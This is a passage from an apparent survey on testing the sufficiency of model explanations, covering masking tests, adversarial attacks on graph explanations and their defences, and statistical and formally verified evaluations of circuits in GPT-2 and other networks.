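Crothers and colleagues support the second view with results from a related test, which masks the most important words one at a time until the label changes. Their score is 1 minus the average share of words masked, so a high score means masking a few words was enough to change the label. They ran the test on BERT and RoBERTa with the same explanation method. The table gives percentages for BERT first and RoBERTa second. The F1 score here measures accuracy with equal weight on each class.

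| Task | F1 score | Masking score | Texts whose label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| Toxic comments on news sites | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
| Opinions on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models are almost equally accurate, but RoBERTa's masking score is far lower because its label never changed for 86 per cent of the texts. About 91 per cent of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment can hardly make it toxic. A model that keeps labelling it harmless is therefore correct, although this lowers its score.

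Crothers and colleagues point out that this kind of masking works like a simple adversarial attack. In one news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, BERT's label moves from world news to business news when an attacker changes "vote" to "election", and also when "vote" is masked. Neither change alters the subject of the item, so the new label is an error. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of treating it as a measure of how interpretable a model is.

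Their test masks the words inside the explanation, while a sufficiency test changes those outside it. The argument still applies, arguably more strongly, because changing words that don't affect the correct label should not affect the prediction. This assumes that the correct label stays the same. Replacing "lovely" with "dull" in a film review changes the review's meaning, so a flipped prediction would not be a sign of fragility.

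Training also affects the masking score. After training on texts from one type of attack, BERT's score on ordinary comments from news sites rose from 10 to 81 per cent, while its score on film reviews barely changed, from 49 to 50. Training may have changed which words the models use as well as how easily their labels flip, and each score comes from only about 200 texts. Still, the score on news comments rose by 71 points with the same explanation method, so it is hard to attribute the score to the method alone.

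Which view is right depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer might use it as a guarantee that the label will hold within a certain distance, in which case a single flip within that distance refutes it, however fragile the model is. But if a loan applicant wants to know which facts decided an application, a flip that requires tiny coordinated changes to hundreds of irrelevant features is weak evidence against the explanation.

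Comparisons are safest within one model. If two explanations of equal size undergo the same changes to the same model, the model's fragility affects both, so a difference in their rejection rates is evidence about the explanations. Crothers and colleagues accept masking scores for comparing explanations of one model but advise against using them to compare models. An auditor who ranks two companies by their rejection rates may only be ranking the robustness of their models.

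Even within one model, a test may fail to separate good explanations from bad ones if the model is fragile. The critical radius is the smallest perturbation size that can flip the label. In the example with weights of −0.1, it is 0.043 for the ten bright pixels and 0.041 for ten arbitrary black ones, so a test at 0.05 rejects both. With weights of −0.01, the radii are 0.43 and 0.25, so a test at any size between them accepts the bright pixels and rejects the black ones.

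### Attacks that move the explanation

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the label. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network that correctly flags a malicious user, with the explanation that the user is connected to other malicious accounts. The attacker adds a few connections to ordinary users. The network still flags the account, but the explanation now points to the ordinary users, who may come under suspicion.

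The attack changes the graph while keeping its label and runs the explanation method again, whereas a sufficiency test holds the explanation fixed. Even if the new explanation differs from the old one, the old one may still be sufficient for the original graph, and both may be adequate. For the classifier that labels a graph positive if it contains at least one edge, any edge is a sufficient explanation, so a method can correctly highlight one edge before a small change and another afterwards. An auditor who requires explanations to stay the same would wrongly reject that method.

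The attack can also lead to a wrong conclusion about the explanation method. If an auditor unknowingly tests explanations of tampered inputs, some of those explanations will be inadequate, but a high rejection rate would not show that the method performs badly on ordinary inputs.

In 2024, two groups measured how much explanations change as an attacker is allowed to alter more edges. Li, Geisler and colleagues gave their attacker, GXAttack, full access to the model and to PGExplainer, a common explanation method. They used artificial graphs with known explanations and measured how far PGExplainer's explanations overlapped with these. They defined overlap as the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in either. On one graph with 970 edges, the attack changed an average of 5.6 edges per explained node. The overlap fell from 0.64 to 0.38, while only 0.2 per cent of the predicted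 labels changed. Changing 15 random edges left the overlap at 0.64.

The damage on this graph grew sharply as the maximum budget rose from 1 to 10 edges, then levelled off because the attack stopped using additional edges after its 100 optimisation steps. With 300 steps, the loss of overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.36. GXAttack also affected methods it was not designed for. The overlap for GNNExplainer, another widely used method, fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on the same graph.

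These figures may overstate how much the explanation methods are at fault. The labels hardly changed, but the probability of the original label moved by 14 percentage points on average, so the model may have been using the altered graphs somewhat differently. The known explanations describe the original graphs and may not fully apply to the altered ones.

The attacker in the study by Li, Pang and colleagues knows only the edges in the explanation and the objective that the explanation method optimises. The attack may not delete any edge of the original explanation, and it has to keep the graph's structure similar. When two edges were changed in graphs of molecules, 65 per cent of the original explanation disappeared for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and 70 per cent for GSAT. The effect grew when more edges could be changed.

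Part of this movement occurs even without an optimised attack. Random changes to the same molecules replaced 35 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanation, 45 per cent of PGExplainer's and 26 per cent of GSAT's. For PGExplainer, the optimised attack added only about 20 percentage points to the 45 per cent.

Li, Pang and colleagues tried several simple defences and found none adequate. Comparing a graph's structure before and after the attack did not help, because the two versions were over 95 per cent similar. Hiding the explanation method's objective weakened the attack, but the attack still replaced 43 to 49 per cent of the explanation on the molecules.

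XGNNCert, a certified defence that some of the same researchers published in 2025, runs the explanation method on many subgraphs and keeps the edges that receive the most votes. Each changed edge can affect only a limited number of votes, so there is a provable limit on how far the attacker can move the result.

A simplified calculation shows where the guaranteed perturbation size comes from. Suppose there are 30 subgraphs and each changed edge affects one of them. An edge in the explanation has 24 votes, and its strongest rival outside has 13. Five changes can at worst make the count 19 to 18, which keeps the edge in the explanation. Six could put the rival ahead, so the guaranteed size for this edge is five. With 30 subgraphs, it could never exceed 14. The guarantee concerns overlap with the explanation of the unperturbed graph, so if that explanation was already insufficient, the defence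 preserves an insufficient explanation.

### When an explanation ought to change

For text, Manna and Sett proposed in 2024 that an explanation should change when an attack changes the prediction, a property they call adversarial sensitivity. For example, when replacing "lovely" with "dull" in the film review flips the label, an explanation method that still highlights "great" fails to show the reason for the new label, while one that now highlights "dull" and "thin" reflects the model's change.

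Results from Crothers and colleagues fit this expectation, although they were studying something else. They ran the masking test on texts that four types of attack had altered to change the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa. The masking score was higher than on ordinary texts in 29 of 32 combinations of model, task and attack. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, it rose from 30 per cent to between 70 and 79 per cent. They attribute this to the method usually ranking the altered words near the top, so masking these few words was often enough to restore the original label.

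Adversarial sensitivity is a weak requirement by itself, since a method that highlights random words would also change its explanation after nearly every attack. Like the attacks on graph explanations, it tests how the method responds to a new input, not whether "great" and "lovely" were sufficient for the original review.

### Tracing a rejection to its cause

After a rejection, an auditor can run several checks to find out whether the explanation is at fault:

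1. Obtain a trusted copy of the input and explain it again. If the label is the same but the explanation is different, test both explanations on the trusted copy. If only the new one passes, tampering is a likely cause.
2. Mask random features, in the same amount as the test does, and measure the model's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar check for choosing a test. If accuracy collapses, fine-tune a copy of the model on random masks and try again. If accuracy recovers, the masked inputs still contained the necessary information and the original model was reacting to the masking.
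3. Undo the changes in the rejected input piece by piece, as long as the label stays flipped. If one meaningful change remains, such as a different value for race, the explanation has probably left out something important. If hundreds of tiny changes remain and none of them matters alone, the model is fragile.
4. Run the same test on random explanations of the same size. If these fail just as often, the test cannot distinguish the explanation from arbitrary ones at that perturbation size.

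These checks can disagree, and a fine-tuned copy is only indirect evidence about the original model. Comparing mild and severe deletions takes less computation and is often informative. For example, Fid- deletes more of the complement than EST usually does, and it rejected far more of DIR's adequate image explanations. This suggests that unusual inputs are a cause. An auditor could test this by fine-tuning a copy of DIR on randomly reduced images and checking whether the difference in rejection rates disappears.

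## The same tests applied to circuits inside a model

Some explanations consist of parts of the model instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out a particular task. Depending on the study, the components are neurons, filters in an image network, attention heads (units of a language model that move information between words) or the connections between such units, called edges.

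The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the model from copying the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the output.

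### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the tester keeps it and changes the complement, which is now every component outside the circuit. The network can't run with components missing, so the tester has to supply replacements for their activations, the numbers they output. This is called patching or ablation. For IOI it can work as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John and record its output.
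2. Run it on a similar sentence with three different names and store every activation.
3. Run the first sentence again, but give each component outside the circuit its stored activation from the other sentence.
4. Compare the new output with the recorded one.

This is called resample ablation. Other testers set the activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Each of these options is a perturbation family. Zeroed activations, like inputs with deleted words, may be unlike anything in the model's training.

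An explanation of a single prediction only has to hold for one input, but a circuit is meant to explain a task, so it has to hold for all of the task's inputs. A tester can therefore vary the input as well as the replacement activations, and each try is a pair of one input and one set of replacements. In this literature, "budget" often has a third meaning, the number of edges a circuit may keep, which is the size of the explanation.

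### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits, known because the models were compiled from short programs, and to four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits perform IOI, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), greater-than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) and docstring (naming the next argument in the documentation of a Python function).

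| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to score higher on a random input | both synthetic |
| Independence | The scores of the model without the circuit are unrelated to those of the full model | both synthetic, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing a superfluous edge, over 90% of the time | both synthetic, induction, docstring |
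| Sufficiency | The circuit is closer to the model than a random circuit is, less than 90% of the time | all four discovered, depending on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | all four discovered against random circuits from the complement; all but docstring against random circuits from the whole model |

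A circuit passes each of the first three tests if it does not reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit. The equivalence test also ignores the size of differences, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half of the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass.

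In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if the data refute the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, built from random paths through the network. At their 5 per cent significance level, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits significantly outperformed random circuits as large as 90 per cent of the full model. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that were 30 per cent of the model's size.

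These results show that the circuits aren't arbitrary, but a random circuit can be a weak baseline. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison in four language models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. At the smallest size at which the discovered circuits reproduced at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, random edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, reproducing almost none of it.

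Circuits can also pass these tests with unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either circuit much less faithful to the model.

### Average inputs and worst inputs

All these comparisons summarise behaviour over many inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three of the same circuits did worst. For each task, it tested a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs. It measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero if the two are identical. If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.7 per cent, and a divergence of 14 means less than one in a million.

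The original studies used matched replacements. In IOI, for instance, the replacement sentence kept the place and object and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested both kinds. The matched maxima in the table are calculated from the means and standard deviations they report.

| Circuit | Any replacement: mean | Any replacement: 99th percentile | Any replacement: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: maximum |
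|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | about 8.8 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | about 10.7 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | – |

Using matched replacements cut the IOI circuit's mean divergence by almost 90 per cent but its maximum divergence by only about 40 per cent. The circuit would therefore score much better under an averaging rule, but it would still do poorly under a worst-case rule because it fails badly on some sentences.

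uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend unmatched replacements on the ground that the published account of the IOI circuit gives the place and object no role, so changing them shouldn't matter. This is a fair test of that account. But unmatched activations also mix two different scenes inside one network, which may be an off-distribution state, so part of the divergence may come from the replacement itself.

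The worst cases support both readings. In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the model answers "Tiffany" while the circuit answers "them". uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, because six of the ten worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. But the other four involve a basketball, and five of the ten pairs use the same replacement sentence. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement, a function with an argument called "file", and the circuit often answers "file" although that word isn't in the input.

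A large divergence does not always change the answer. Even in the greater-than circuit's ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

Testing a sample of pairs can put an upper bound on how common bad pairs are, but not on how bad the worst one is. The largest divergence among 59 independent pairs exceeds the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for Anchors. The million pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 2,000 inputs, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as only 1,000 independent pairs.

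### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Inputs on which the model makes a mistake are another kind of hard input. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers. The table shows results for GPT-2 small on IOI, where the answer is one of two names. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automated search methods. The margin score compares the correct name's lead over the other name in the circuit with its lead in the model, and a score of 1 means the leads are equal.

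| Circuit | Margin score, averages | Agreement on correct / wrong answers, averages | Agreement on correct / wrong answers, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 0.96 | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% |

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit gives the correct name whenever it doesn't repeat GPT-2's error. When average activations replace those of the components outside the circuit, Wang and colleagues' circuit is right in 85 per cent of the cases where GPT-2 is wrong. It performs the task better than GPT-2 does, which makes it an inaccurate account of the model.

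A circuit can have high average agreement with the model while reproducing few of its errors, because the errors are rare. In one of the study's test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 sentences. At that error rate, a circuit that agreed with 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers and 15.2 per cent of its errors would agree with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all sentences.

The model's errors that the circuit failed to reproduce came largely from parts of the model outside it. Zhang and colleagues made 63 additions to the circuit, each restoring the output of an attention head at a particular word position. On new sentences, this raised the circuit's agreement with the full model on errors from 14 to 75 per cent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points.

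One objection is that models make errors mostly on close calls, where any small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, agreement was 80 per cent on all correct answers, 55 per cent on errors and 47 per cent on correct answers with small margins, so close calls can account for the gap between correct answers and errors. On IOI, some gap remained for every circuit they tested.

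### Proving that a circuit holds over a range

None of these studies rules out failures on inputs or replacements that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to cover continuous ranges instead. Let f(x) be the model's output and f_C(x | α) the circuit's output when the complement has activations α. They define two conditions:

- Input robustness: |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of x, with α fixed, for example at zero.
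- Patching robustness: |f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the complement can produce on inputs within ε of x.

The tolerance δ applies to the score of the correct class, so a circuit can fail even if the predicted label stays the same. In practice, each circuit has to meet the condition around three images of the same class.

For example, suppose a network outputs 2a + b, where a and b are components that copy the first and second input features. The circuit is a alone, and its output may differ from the network's by at most δ = 0.5. On the input (1, 0.4), the network outputs 2.4, while the circuit with b set to zero outputs 2, a difference of 0.4. Raising the second feature by more than 0.1 pushes the difference above 0.5, so the circuit is input-robust only up to a radius of 0.1. Under patching robustness, b starts at 0.4 and changes by at most ε, so the circuit passes up to a radius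 of 0.5.

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, a copy of the model runs on the nearby input z and passes its activations to the components outside the circuit. The circuit search removes components one at a time, as verified searches do with input features, and the verifier has 45 seconds for each check.

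They compared this with a search that checks δ only on the three images themselves. The table shows the share of that search's circuits that failed input robustness, the average circuit size from each search, and how long the verified search took. TaxiNet predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images.

| Model | Components | Radius ε | Sampled circuits that fail | Circuit size, sampled → verified | Time |
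|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 80.8% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 53.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 72.4% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 90.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 min |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but the sampled search takes well under a second. The sampled search is also a weak baseline, since it never tries an input near the three images. The failure rates show that agreement on those images doesn't extend to nearby inputs, but a search that also tried fifty nearby inputs might have different failure rates.

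In the patching robustness test, 37 to 67 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages failed. These rates exclude timeouts, which matter most for CIFAR-10, where 31 per cent of the checks did not finish. Between 37 and 68 per cent of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zeros fail, depending on how those checks would have ended. The verified searches took 3 to 90 minutes.

### Larger ranges and looser tolerances

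On the MNIST network, the failure rate rises with the radius in both tests. The tests use different tolerances (2.0 for inputs and 0.5 for patching), so their rates are not comparable.

| Radius ε | Input robustness: sampled circuits that fail | Input robustness: verified size | Patching robustness: zero-patched circuits that fail | Patching robustness: verified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 54% | 14.5 | 13% | 11.3 |
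| 0.009 | 75% | 15.8 | 34% | 16.8 |
| 0.010 | 81% | 15.8 | 42% | 17.0 |
| 0.050 | 100% | 28.8 | 99% | 23.2 |

At a radius of 0.05, the input-robust circuit contains 29 of the 34 neurons on average and takes 28 minutes to find. It is certainly sufficient within that radius, but it hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

At a radius of 0.005, the patching-robust circuit has 11 neurons, while the search that replaces activations with zeros keeps about 20. A small circuit can meet the patching guarantee here because activations from nearly identical images are nearly the same as the originals. At a radius of zero, the replacement would change nothing, and even an empty circuit would pass. In a related experiment by Hadad and colleagues that combined both conditions, one search ended with an empty circuit.

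The two conditions can be compared directly on TaxiNet because both used the same tolerance. At a radius of 0.005, circuits found with zeros failed input robustness 90.5 per cent of the time and patching robustness 7 per cent. As in the example with a and b, the gap is probably due to input robustness keeping the zeros, while patching robustness uses activations close to the originals.

Loosening the tolerance can raise the failure rate. On TaxiNet, the failure rate rose from 68 per cent at a δ of 0.5 to 94 per cent at 1.2. A looser tolerance can't make a fixed circuit start to fail, but the search builds a new circuit each time, and a looser tolerance lets it remove more components. The average sampled circuit shrank from 6.8 filters to 5.4.

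The verdict also depends on how the output is measured. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 27 per cent of the sampled MNIST circuits failed instead of 81 per cent.

### Adding a component can break a circuit

A sufficient circuit can fail once a component is added, unlike an explanation made of input features that passes in every extension. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and has three components that each output x. The network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. The third component alone is a sufficient circuit, because the network still outputs x when the other two are replaced with zeros. Adding the first component to the circuit makes the output 2x, so the circuit fails.

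This can make a search that removes one component at a time stop too early. Removing any single component from this network changes its output, so the search returns the whole network and misses the one-component circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components cannot break a circuit if three conditions hold. The test must require both kinds of robustness at once, the range used for replacements must include the range of inputs, and every mixture of activations from different inputs in that range must count as possible. Under these conditions, the search ends with a circuit from which no part can be removed. Allowing these mixtures makes the test stricter. In the example, the first two components could then take their values from different inputs and would no longer cancel out, so with a small tolerance the third component alone would fail.

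### How far the guarantees reach

The verified networks have between 8 and 72 components. *Query Circuits* (2025) counts 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Testing each edge once with a limit of 45 seconds could take up to 201 days for one circuit. Many checks would probably time out, because verifiers still handle language model architectures poorly.

Each proof covers only inputs close to three images, so it guarantees nothing about a fourth image of the same digit. The tests on language models cover more varied inputs but prove less about them. Those inputs still come from templates, and the IOI sentences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used contain only eight different objects.

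The proofs also cover a narrow range of replacements. The proofs of input robustness use zeros, and those of patching robustness use activations from almost identical images. Language-model studies often use activations from a different sentence. A circuit that passes with one kind of replacement may fail with another. When Zhang and colleagues switched from average to resampled activations, the published docstring circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 77 to 47 per cent.
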